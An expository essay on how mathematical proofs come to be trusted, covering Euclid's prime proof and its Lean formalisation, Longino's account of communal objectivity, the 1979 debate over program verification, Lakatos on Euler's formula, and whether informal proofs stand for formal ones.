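# Mathematical proof as knowledge certified by communal checking, without experiment

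## Proof, objectivity and communal checking

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must hold if certain starting assumptions hold. Mathematicians treat a question as settled once someone has proved the answer and other mathematicians have checked the proof without finding a mistake. They run no experiments and take no measurements, yet their agreement can last for millennia. Around 300 BC, Euclid proved in his *Elements* that there are infinitely many prime numbers (whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves), and mathematicians still accept the result.

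The kind of evidence that other sciences rely on is not enough to establish a mathematical statement. Twin primes, for example, are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. Calculation strongly suggests that the pairs never run out, and a chemist with that many confirming cases and no exception would have accepted the claim long ago. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Commentary on Euclid IX.20*, written when there was a great deal of such evidence and no proof, concluded that mathematicians had "neither certainty nor understanding" on the point.

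So something other than observation keeps mathematicians in agreement. One possible explanation comes from the philosophy of science, where several thinkers have argued that results become objective through organised criticism, in which members of a community check each other's work. Mathematics has this criticism but no experiments, so it is the main test of that view. What the test can show depends largely on what mathematicians are checking.

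### Informal and formal proof

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt as a starting point without proof. A theorem is a statement they have proved from axioms, usually by way of earlier theorems. Most pure mathematicians today work from a short list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC, though few think about it day to day. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, traces the modern attitude to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s wanted axioms to be clear and free of contradiction but did not require them to be self-evident truths. On this view, every theorem is conditional on the axioms used to prove it.

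The word "proof" has two rather different meanings. An informal proof, the kind journals print and students learn, is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps for a trained reader to fill in. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a formal language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) explains that a formal proof requires first fixing an alphabet of symbols and the strings of symbols that count as formulas, then the axioms and a finite set of inference rules. For example, the rule modus ponens lets one derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The theorem is the last formula on the list.

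Pelc's definition requires a mechanical method for telling whether a formula is an axiom, so a clerk or a computer with no idea what the symbols mean can check a finished list of formulas line by line. For sufficiently strong theories, however, no mechanical method can tell whether a given formula has a proof. Informal proofs do not allow mechanical checking. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Granville quotes, says that their authors write for easy understanding, omit routine logical steps and assume an enormous amount of context.

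### Euclid's proof, with its gaps

Suppose somebody offers a finite list of primes, p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ. Euclid's argument, in modern dress, finds a prime that is missing from it:

> Let n be one more than the product of the listed primes. Some prime p divides n (a, b). If p were on the list, it would also divide the product, and hence the difference between n and the product (c). That difference is 1, which no prime divides (d), so p is not on the list.

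For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, the product is 30,030 and n is 30,031. As explained in a note from the University of Cambridge, n need not be prime, since 30,031 is 59 × 509. The proof still works because neither of those primes is on the list.

The letters mark places where the reader has to supply something. At (a), the reader must check that n is not 1, because no prime divides 1. At (b), the reader needs to know that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, which Euclid had proved earlier in the *Elements*. At (c), the reader needs to know that a number that divides two others also divides their difference, and at (d), again, that no prime divides 1. Euclid's first readers had to supply even more, because in the translation that Clark University hosts, he argues about only three primes, A, B and C, and trusts the reader to see that the same reasoning works for a list of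 any length.

The Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) has worked through this proof in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written as code. Gap (a) is the one that readers are least likely to notice. Unpacked, with the symbols turned back into English, it runs as follows:

1. Every number on the list is prime. (Assumption)
2. No prime is 0. (Earlier theorem)
3. No number on the list is 0. (From 1 and 2)
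4. A product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0. (Earlier theorem)
5. The product of the list is not 0. (From 3 and 4)
6. Adding 1 to a number gives 1 only if the number is 0. (Earlier theorem)
7. So n is not 1. (From 5 and 6)

A formal proof in the strict sense would continue downwards, replacing each earlier theorem with its own list until only axioms remained. In practice Lean users cite theorems from a library. Gap (d) then takes a single line of code:

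`have p_not_dvd_one : ¬p ∣ 1 := Nat.Prime.not_dvd_one p_prime`

The claim that p does not divide 1 is to the left of the `:=`. The library's name for the theorem that no prime divides 1 is to the right, applied to the fact that p is prime.

As ZIB remarks, the step that fills gap (a) is the only one in the proof that uses the assumption that the listed numbers are prime. The whole numbers in Lean start at 0, and a list containing 0 would make the product 0 and n equal to 1, at which point the argument stops. Nobody reading the prose version worries about this or needs to, but that version relies on the same step.

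Even the sentence "there are infinitely many primes" has several formal versions, five of which ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024) lists. In one, the set of primes is infinite; in another, every finite set of numbers leaves out some prime; in a third, every number has a prime above it. Mathematicians switch between these without comment, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent. In Lean's main library, Mathlib, the theorem is "for every n there is a prime at least as large as n". Its proof, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* reproduces, multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n instead of a list of primes, adds 1, and takes the smallest prime factor of the result.

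### Longino's four conditions

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino asked how scientific inquiry can be objective if social and cultural values help to shape it. She treated inquiry as something communities do, and looked for objectivity in that communal activity rather than in the individual scientist.

The argument starts from a gap between data and theory. In a later essay, *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino grants that observation and experiment supply the hardest grounds to overturn when judging a theory. But theories go beyond the data. The data may show that two things occur together, for example, while the hypothesis is that one causes the other. Scientists connect the two with background assumptions, and under different assumptions the same data can support different hypotheses. Other scientists, if they see things differently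 enough to notice what a colleague takes for granted, can stop that colleague's preferences from deciding which assumptions are used, which the data alone cannot do.

Longino sets four conditions for criticism within a community to make its results objective. The community needs publicly recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. It must do more than tolerate dissent, and its beliefs must change over time because of what critics say. It needs shared public standards, themselves open to criticism, so that a critic can show why an objection matters to everyone else's goals. Lastly, it must give qualified critics equal standing, so that agreement comes from discussion and not from political or economic power or from excluding people. The more fully a community meets these conditions, the more objective its results are.

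Equal standing is the condition most likely to draw objections, but Longino does not mean that everybody has equal authority on every subject regardless of training or past record. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she wrote and later revised, she calls the equality "tempered": every perspective starts out with the capacity to contribute, but people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or to answer it.

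Longino (2001), in *The Fate of Knowledge*, directs her argument at scientific knowledge and sees reasons to extend it to knowledge in general, "or at least empirical knowledge in general". That qualification leaves out mathematics, so applying the four conditions to mathematics extends her account. The extension is natural, since a community of mathematicians can have or lack venues, responsiveness, standards and standing.

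### What mathematics can test

In a laboratory science, it is hard to tell how much lasting agreement is due to criticism. Chemists criticise each other's work, but they also run experiments, which may well settle their disputes. Mathematical proof does not rely on experiment, so if mathematicians still reach lasting agreement, criticism can apparently produce it without help from observation. That would support Longino's account of objectivity.

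Mathematicians might instead agree because proofs are unusually easy to agree about, whatever the community around them is like. Longino's disagreement with Karl Popper helps show why. Popper also put criticism at the centre of science, but he sometimes treated it as purely a matter of logic, in which a theory either contradicts an observation or does not. Longino objects that many logical routes run between a hypothesis and a body of data, depending on the assumptions people bring. This objection has very little force against a formal proof, because every assumption is listed and the rules fix what follows from what. If mathematicians wrote only formal proofs, critics with different points of view would have little to discuss beyond the choice of axioms and definitions. But mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, whose readers fill the gaps from their own training, and one reader can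 fill a gap wrongly where another would object.

De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, examine the same issue through a historical case. They say that measurements in the sciences give people evidence on which all of them can agree, and that in mathematics the logical structure of an argument also provides such evidence. They study a group of Italian geometers, chiefly Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, who classified the surfaces that polynomial equations define. The classification was a breakthrough and has lasted, but the group also published faulty proofs and some false statements, and errors often went unnoticed. Enriques in particular trusted a kind of inner sight. He and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a statement that Enriques found evident. When Conforto told him on a walk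 that he could not see its truth, Enriques stopped, pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill, and replied that Conforto might as well say he did not see the dog.

De Toffoli and Fontanari place the fault in the arguments, because Enriques was appealing to an ability that other people did not share, which left them nothing to check. A follower of Longino could say instead that a famous professor brushed aside a student's objection, which is a failure to respond to criticism and arguably a failure of equal standing too. A single school of geometers is too little evidence to decide between these readings. The first seems better, though, because it is hard to see what a more responsive Enriques could have offered Conforto apart from the proof that neither of them had.

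Line Edslev Andersen, in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof* (2021), finds merit in both explanations. Proofs are deductive and surveyable, meaning that a competent person can go through all of one and check it, but the community accepts a purported proof only after a number of experts have checked it. This looks right, and it makes the two explanations more compatible than they first appeared, since step-by-step arguments let experts catch each other's mistakes. It also limits what other fields can borrow from mathematics. If the social arrangements work well only on arguments that critics can check step by step, a field without such arguments could meet all four of Longino's conditions and its members could still go on disagreeing.

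### True, certified and understood

When people say that mathematicians "know" a theorem, they may mean that it is true, that the community has certified it, or that somebody understands it. A theorem can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

A mathematical statement can be true without having been proved. Late in the 1700s mathematicians conjectured that there are roughly x/log(x) primes below x. This was already true in 1800, though Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin did not prove it, independently, until 1896. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms and rules of the usual kind can prove every truth about the whole numbers.

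A mathematical result is certified when a community comes to treat it as settled and lets others rely on it. David Hume described something similar in 1739, in a passage that Granville quotes. He wrote that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows with each rereading, grows further when friends approve, and is complete only with the applause of the learned world. A result can be published without being certified. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), recalled published theorems that people in the field generally knew to be false or to have incomplete proofs, which a newcomer could find out only by asking around. Certification also does not guarantee that a result is true. De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that competent people have checked and accepted as a proof, but which may still contain a fatal error.

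People understand theorems to different degrees. Somebody who understands a theorem can see why it holds, rebuild the argument in their own words and use its ideas elsewhere. A reader can check every line of a proof and still not understand the theorem in this way. In 1877 Georg Cantor wrote to Richard Dedekind about his own one-to-one matching between the points of spaces of different dimensions, "I see it, but I don't believe it." Enriques, by contrast, was sure that he saw why his statement was true, and it went into the book on rational surfaces that he was preparing with Conforto. In 1947, after Enriques's death, Conforto wrote that the statement perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

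## Whether a proof is what mathematicians accept

The community's role in certifying proofs could be taken to mean that a proof is simply whatever mathematicians accept as one. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), a famous paper about software, comes close to this view. In the 1970s a number of computer scientists hoped to make programs reliable through program verification, which is mathematically proving that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what it is supposed to do). De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification was bound to fail because its supporters had misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe theorems.

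### The argument of 1979

Premise by premise, the argument is roughly this:

1. Mathematicians do not come to believe theorems by checking formal proofs.
2. An informal proof does not settle the matter by itself either.
3. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it, generalising it and using the result.
4. Proofs that real programs are correct are so long and dull that nobody will do any of this with them.
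5. So proofs about programs cannot earn belief in the way that theorems do.

De Millo and colleagues' main example of formal proof is *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead set out to derive mathematics from logic. After three enormous volumes they had not got beyond the elementary facts of arithmetic. De Millo and colleagues also cite an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even if it started from set theory and elementary analysis.

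"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" illustrates that informal proofs do not settle matters by themselves with the example of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's work, neither could. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider the problem.

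On their account, mathematicians come to believe a proof through a long series of encounters with other people. A mathematician with a new proof rushes off to tell a colleague, and reconsiders if the colleague is bored or doubtful. Drafts circulate, then referees and later a wider audience read the paper. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms. Other mathematicians use the theorem in larger proofs, where a false result might lead to a contradiction, and some find that it connects with their own field. At first, hardly anyone understood forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in set theory in the 1960s. Others then reinterpreted it in algebraic terms, generalised it and found the generalisations useful, and by 1979 graduate students were routinely learning it.

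Program verifications don't go through this process. De Millo and colleagues imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof of correctness, and point out that nobody will sketch that proof on a napkin or corner a colleague to explain it. They reprint one condition from the verification of a fast Fourier transform, a standard numerical algorithm. It is a dense block of set notation that few people would choose to read.

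Supporters of verification replied that people read and enjoy correctness proofs for small algorithms, and that large systems are built out of small algorithms. De Millo and colleagues accepted the claim about small algorithms but denied that large systems are built out of them. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a real system consists of user interfaces and error messages. They also stressed that changing a single line can wreck a program, so a proof about last week's version may not hold for this week's.

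They also considered handing the whole job to a computer. They thought programmers would then have to accept the computer's result on blind faith and might remove safeguards that now seemed unnecessary. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

A separate argument concerns specifications, and it would hold even if people enjoyed reading verifications. People start with an informal idea of what they want from a program, and somebody has to turn it into a formal specification. No formal proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also complicated. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications also keep changing, sometimes daily. When a program fails, its developers may change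 either the program or the specification to make the two match, and after a few rounds neither is an independent check on the other.

### Three claims about acceptance

"Proof is a social process" can mean at least three different things, and the 1979 paper runs them together:

- Acceptance makes a proof. An argument is a proof because mathematicians accept it, and there is nothing further for them to be right or wrong about.
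- Acceptance is evidence of a proof. Whether an argument works does not depend on anyone's opinion, but if competent people have examined it and accepted it, it probably does.
- A proof's value lies in its being shared. People get understanding and new methods from a proof, and they get them by reading it and passing it on.

De Millo and colleagues assume a standard that an accepted argument can fail to meet, even though they sound as if they believe that acceptance makes a proof. They deny that a proof has an "independent existence" and write that "the proof by itself is nothing". But they also say of the two groups of topologists that one proof or the other was obviously incorrect, although both had survived inspection by people who badly wanted to refute them. And they say that mathematicians believe an established theorem *could* be derived by formal logic, even if nobody ever does so.

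Most of the paper supports the claim that acceptance is evidence that a proof is correct. Each stage a proof passes through, from discussion with a colleague at the blackboard to use in other people's work years later, is another chance for someone to notice a mistake.

Mathematicians' habit of reproving theorems supports the claim about value. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, notes that Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the first proof of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, and later published six more. Two others were found in his papers after his death, and there are now more than two hundred published proofs. Some of these may have added a little confidence, but nobody needs two hundred proofs to be confident, so people must get something else from them.

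If verifications are dull and nobody reads them, they lack the value that comes from sharing, but people may still have good reason to believe them. The case against verification is weak on this point because it depends on human readers being the only source of evidence that a proof is correct.

### Replies about belief and understanding

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport criticized the paper in one of the replies that its publisher, Communications of the ACM, printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* in November 1979. Lamport wrote that a theorem either can or cannot be derived from a set of axioms, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". This directly denies that acceptance makes a proof, but it does not address the other two claims. Lamport was happy to rely on human acceptance as a standard, and he asked the ACM to make programmers convince readers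 that their published programs were correct, as mathematicians have to convince each other about theorems.

In a note accompanying his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explains that this request was the whole purpose of the letter. The ACM's policy on publishing algorithms had appeared in the same issue as the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues. It set rules for the form of the code and even the comments, but did not require any argument that the algorithm worked. Lamport jokingly blamed De Millo and colleagues for this omission, but the journal printed his letter as a rebuttal. In the note he credits them with some excellent observations, but complains that they contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters.

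De Millo, Lipton and Perlis responded that their view was, in a manner of speaking, the opposite of Lamport's, since they did not think certainty was possible. The two views can both be right, though, because Lamport's claim was about whether a theorem follows from axioms, and theirs was about whether anybody can be certain that it does.

W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, replied to the paper almost line by line. Maurer answered the charge that verifications are not messages with a story about a colleague who could not work out why a certain short sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, comparing neighbours. If two neighbours are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and moves back one place. Its position, I, therefore moves back and forth, and it is not obvious that the program will ever reach the end of the list.

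Maurer was about a mile down the interstate from the office when the answer came to mind, and Maurer rushed back to tell the colleague. The trick is to count all the pairs of numbers that are out of order, however far apart they are. With a little experimenting, Maurer used this count, U, to form the quantity 2U − I + 99. When the program moves forward without swapping, I goes up by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. When it swaps two neighbours, U drops by 1, which takes off 2, and the step back adds 1, so the quantity again falls by 1. If the swap happens at the very start of the list, the program has to step forward instead, and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is a whole number that cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling for ever, and the program must stop.

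This is a nice proof, and Maurer clearly enjoyed it. De Millo and colleagues replied that it supported their argument, because the program was eleven lines long, clean and interesting. They asked whether Maurer would have turned the car round for a report generator in accounting software, which probably nobody would do.

Maurer's better reply was to compare verifiers with compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions. People trust what a compiler produces even though nobody reads it, and Maurer hoped they would one day trust verifiers too. On the length of formal proofs, Maurer calculated that a computer carrying out a million instructions a second could check the 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours. A machine-checked proof also doesn't have to start from the axioms each time, since it can cite theorems that have already been verified,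 as Lean users do with Mathlib.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could cite machine-checked correctness proofs for an optimising compiler and for parts of operating systems, and formal proofs of the prime number theorem and the four colour theorem. De Millo and colleagues had wrongly predicted that an automatic verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a program of real size, because anything that large and complex made by people is bound to contain mistakes. They had also argued that belief in a verification nobody reads would have to be blind faith, but a machine check gives people grounds for belief that do not depend on readers.

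Asperti and colleagues nonetheless agree that proof has a social side, which they call uncontroversial. They think proof has traditionally served two purposes, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why, and that computers could take over much of the certifying while people continue to do the explaining. They also want checking to help mathematicians while they are still working, as type checkers help programmers by catching certain errors as soon as the code is written. With a similar tool, a mathematician could change a definition and see at once which parts of a proof no longer hold. On this view, formal checking makes it easier for people to criticise and revise each other's work, whereas De Millo and colleagues saw it as a rival to that process.

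Lipton had mixed feelings about the paper by 2019, and returned to the subject with DeMillo in 2026. The title of the 2019 post comes from a complaint that the paper was too polemical for a planned collection of classics in computer science. In the post, Lipton mainly defends the claim about value. The best example is sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Thomas Hales solved it in three dimensions with a proof so laborious that doubts lingered, then used formal methods to remove them. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions with a proof that several people understood within days. Within a week, Viazovska and four colleagues had adapted it to 24 dimensions. This is a good reason to prefer Viazovska's kind of proof, but not a reason to doubt Hales's theorem.

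### Replies about specifications and machines

The argument about specifications has held up better. Maurer conceded it in 1979, distinguishing program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted). Only program correctness can be proved, and Maurer thought mistakes in specifications were usually more common than mistakes in programs. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, found them much more expensive too, since correcting one often meant rewriting the system. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which 40 percent of software maintenance time went on improvements users had asked for, and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Lipton was still asking in 2019 who proves that the specification is correct.

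The complaint that developers adjust programs and specifications to fit each other is less damaging. These adjustments don't invalidate a proof that the two agree, but the proof then gives less assurance that either is what anybody needed.

The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program verification* (1988), attacked verification on different grounds. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures running on physical machines. People can prove things about algorithms but not what a physical machine will do, so on Fetzer's view verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. His objection would be just as strong if every computer scientist had read and accepted the verification.

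Fetzer's article made people angry. In March 1989 *Communications of the ACM* printed *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten computer scientists who called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had published such claims. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, but argued that only inconclusive methods apply to physical systems, so people should not pursue verification in the belief that it guarantees how a program will perform.

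Put like that, the point is correct but fairly modest. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, says that it counts only against someone who thinks verification lets us give up testing altogether. Physicists, too, prove theorems about mathematical models of the world and then check the predictions. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how people test seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all verified. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended, which checks the specification.

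Testing also suffers from the trait of programs that De Millo and colleagues held against verification, which is that tiny changes can have enormous effects. After driving a car for an hour, a driver can predict fairly well how it will handle on a hill. Paulson, however, compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A thousand successful tests may therefore be a poor guide to the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions.

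### Euler's formula

None of these disputes gives much support to the idea that an argument becomes a proof when mathematicians accept it. A better case for it comes from a book that De Millo and colleagues admired, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. The book is a classroom dialogue in which a teacher presents a proof and the students attack it. Lakatos based their objections on ones that mathematicians had made, mostly in the 1800s.

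The theorem is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. Around 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher's proof, which goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, treats the polyhedron as a hollow shell made of rubber:

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. There is now one face fewer, so the task is to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
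2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out.
3. Remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Sometimes this takes away one edge and one face. Sometimes it takes away two edges, one corner and one face. Either way V − E + F stays the same.
4. Stop at the last triangle, which has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face. Since 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the original total was 2.

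It is a lovely argument, and most people who see it are convinced. Then the students produce awkward solids. One is a picture frame made from four pieces of wood, with the joints at the corners counted as edges. Another is a cube with a cube-shaped cavity sealed inside.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

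Both counterexamples break the proof at its first step. If you cut one face out of the picture frame, what remains will not lie flat because of the hole through the middle. If you cut a face out of the hollow cube, you can flatten the outer surface but not the inner one, which is a separate closed box.

One response is to say that these objects are not polyhedra. Lakatos called this "monster-barring" and criticized it harshly, since anyone can save any theorem by excluding whatever contradicts it. A more productive response is to find the step that failed and add the condition it requires to the theorem. The theorem then covers only polyhedra that can be flattened once a face is removed.

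Criticism also changed the definition of a polyhedron. If a polyhedron is a solid, the hollow cube is one polyhedron with a total of 4. If it is a closed surface in one piece, the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, each with a total of 2. Mathematicians had to be more careful about faces, too. If the picture frame is carved from a single board, without joints, its front and back are each one ring-shaped face. It then has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, so its total is 2. This matches the formula only by accident, because the proof assumes that adding diagonals to a face leaves the total unchanged, which is false when the face has a hole. The usual modern statement therefore requires faces without holes. It also allows for holes through the solid, each of which lowers the total by 2, so it correctly gives 0 for the jointed frame.

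The idea that the community helps to make the theorem is partly right. Before anyone had settled what "polyhedron" meant, there may have been no definite answer to whether the picture frame refuted Euler. If people had only ever meant solids without dents or holes, it did not. But the critics were free to choose only the definitions. Once mathematicians have said what counts as a corner, an edge and a face, the jointed frame's total is 0, even if they all agree that it is 2. Asperti and colleagues make the related observation that Lakatos was more concerned with definitions than with the underlying logic. Nobody rescued Euler's formula by changing the meaning of a logical word such as "every", and Lakatos himself wrote that by the 1930s the line between terms whose meaning criticism could stretch and purely logical terms seemed to have become stable.

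The main objection to saying that acceptance makes an argument a proof is that a community could then never discover that it had accepted a mistaken proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It was accepted until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians concluded that Kempe had never had a proof, because the flaw had been in his argument from the start. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe's argument still did not prove it. If acceptance were enough, he would have had a proof until Heawood found the flaw.

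Someone could amend the view to say that a proof is whatever mathematicians *would* accept after unlimited scrutiny, which allows the mathematicians of 1885 to have been wrong. But their acceptance then becomes only evidence of how that scrutiny would end, a claim Lamport did not dispute. The amendment also doesn't explain why mathematicians would reject Kempe's argument after unlimited scrutiny. The obvious explanation is that one of its steps does not follow.

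## Why agreement about a proof is evidence that it is correct

Kempe's argument failed because one of its steps did not follow. But informal proofs leave out most of their steps, so two readers who agree that every step in a proof follows are agreeing partly about steps nobody has written down. Many mathematicians and philosophers think such readers are really agreeing that a formal proof exists, whether or not they would put it that way.

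### The standard view

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof, in practice, is a sketch detailed enough to allow "a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". Yacin Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and tries to state it exactly. On this view, a proof is rigorous, meaning good enough to justify its theorem, if and only if it can be routinely translated into a formal proof.

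According to Hamami, a reader who cannot see why a step follows breaks it into smaller steps until each one matches a rule learned in training. For example, a student who has once proved that a number is even whenever its square is even can afterwards go straight from "a² is even" to "a is even". Each rule has its own proof, which uses earlier rules, and so on back to elementary logic and whatever the student accepted at the start. If we keep replacing rules with their proofs, we eventually reach that starting point, and proof assistants can already take the argument from there down to formal axioms. So any proof that a reader has correctly judged to be rigorous has a formal translation.

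The philosopher Brendan Larvor objected that real proofs depend on their subject matter and not just on logical form. Euclid's proof, for instance, uses the fact that if a whole number greater than 1 divides n, it cannot also divide n + 1. Hamami replies that this is one more learned rule, which applies only to whole numbers. John A. Robinson pointed out that formalising a proof is often surprisingly hard and far from routine. Hamami answers that "routine" here means that an algorithm could do it, and some algorithms are very hard to carry out.

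Hamami also argues for the standard view by describing a game. One mathematician claims to have checked a proof, and another keeps asking "How do you know this?" and "Why does that follow?" The first may answer only with what they knew before making the claim, since otherwise they could do the checking during the game. If they run out of answers, they had not checked the proof properly. Otherwise, the questions end at axioms and elementary logic, and the answers together are very close to a formal proof.

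This seems right about people who have checked properly, but it doesn't establish how often people do. Hamami also grants that the account of how people read is an empirical claim, which the game supports only indirectly.

The philosopher Jody Azzouni holds a looser version of the view. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes his position as being that an informal proof convinces mathematicians that a formal proof exists, but need not contain one in compressed form. Azzouni says mathematicians agree so readily because the proofs they accept are the ones that successfully indicate a formal proof. The Naproche software, which turns proofs written in ordinary language into formal ones, gives the idea some support. *Interpreting Naproche* (2014) reports that building the software revealed many ways a proof's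 wording points to parts of a formal proof. The proofs Naproche handles are simple, though.

### Meaning, and too many formal proofs

In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. Nobody would need a proof to find out what was true, but Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. This is a good argument that proofs do more than certify theorems, but it does little to challenge the standard view, which is about what makes a proof correct.

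Rav's more serious objection is that formal rules cannot capture how readers follow a proof. When an author writes "it follows that", the reader has to work out why by thinking about what the terms mean and what else is known about the subject. Jeremy Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, agrees that readers depend on meaning and background knowledge, but objects that a vague appeal to meaning does not explain how they get things right. If rigour had nothing to do with formal proof, it would also be hard to explain why people who try to formalise accepted proofs generally succeed.

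Weatherall and Wolfson argue that accepted proofs fit formal systems so well because logicians succeeded in designing the systems to fit proofs that mathematicians already accepted. On this account, the existence of a formal proof does not justify mathematicians' belief in a theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson may be right about the direction of explanation, although the fit also extends to many proofs written long after the axioms of set theory were in place. Agreement is still evidence of formal correctness if the proofs mathematicians accept and the proofs they could formalise are largely the same, which Weatherall and Wolfson do not dispute.

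The philosopher Fenner Tanswell, in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, objects that each informal proof has too many formal counterparts. Someone formalising Euclid's proof, for example, can use a list of primes or, as Mathlib does, all the whole numbers up to n, and can choose among at least five versions of the theorem. If an informal proof owes its correctness to a formal one, which one? And what stops an informal proof from matching both a correct formal proof and an incorrect one?

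Hamami replies that the relevant formal proofs are those the routine translation would produce, and that these are all correct if readers judged the informal proof correctly. This answers the question only by assuming that the readers were right. Avigad more usefully replies that having many formal counterparts is an advantage. A reader can be more confident that a proof can be filled in if there are many ways to do it, just as a hiker can be more confident of reaching the next peak if several paths lead there.

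### Matching a formal proof to an informal one

Both replies assume that people can tell when a formal proof matches a particular informal one. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, think this assumption needs more attention. Suppose mathematicians already trust a clumsy proof of some theorem and want to know whether an elegant new proof works too. A formal proof of the theorem wouldn't be enough to tell them, since they already knew that the theorem was provable. The formal proof would have to represent the same theorem and also follow the reasoning of the elegant proof.

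A formal proof can fail to establish the intended theorem because a definition is wrong. In an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity in the proof assistant Isabelle, no number satisfied the definition of "prime". The formal proof followed the informal one well enough, but the theorem applied to no numbers.

To illustrate tracking, DeDeo and Duede give a faulty version of Euclid's proof. Assume that N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and it is larger than N, which contradicts the assumption.

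DeDeo and Duede say that the "therefore" is a mistake, because a number can have no divisors from 2 to N and still not be prime. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. But the argument can be defended, because it assumed that there are no primes above N. On that assumption, any prime factor of M would have to be N or smaller, and no such number divides M. A number greater than 1 that is not prime always has a smaller prime factor, so M would have to be prime. Whether the argument is a proof therefore depends on which missing line the reader supplies. A formal proof of the theorem cannot show which line, if any, the author had in mind.

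DeDeo and Duede conclude that people establish that a formal proof matches an informal one by gathering evidence. They can compare the structure of the two proofs, trace how each informal step led somebody to write a particular piece of code, and see whether either proof helps them understand the other. Formal versions are divided into many small parts, which helps. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, has 17 labelled results in about 13,000 words. The Lean version has at least 910 named definitions and statements, and people can compare many of these with what the mathematicians meant.

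They argue that the standard view cannot provide the deductive certainty it seems to offer, because the match itself is never certain. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wanted certainty, but agreement needs defending here only as evidence, and evidence can be strong without being certain.

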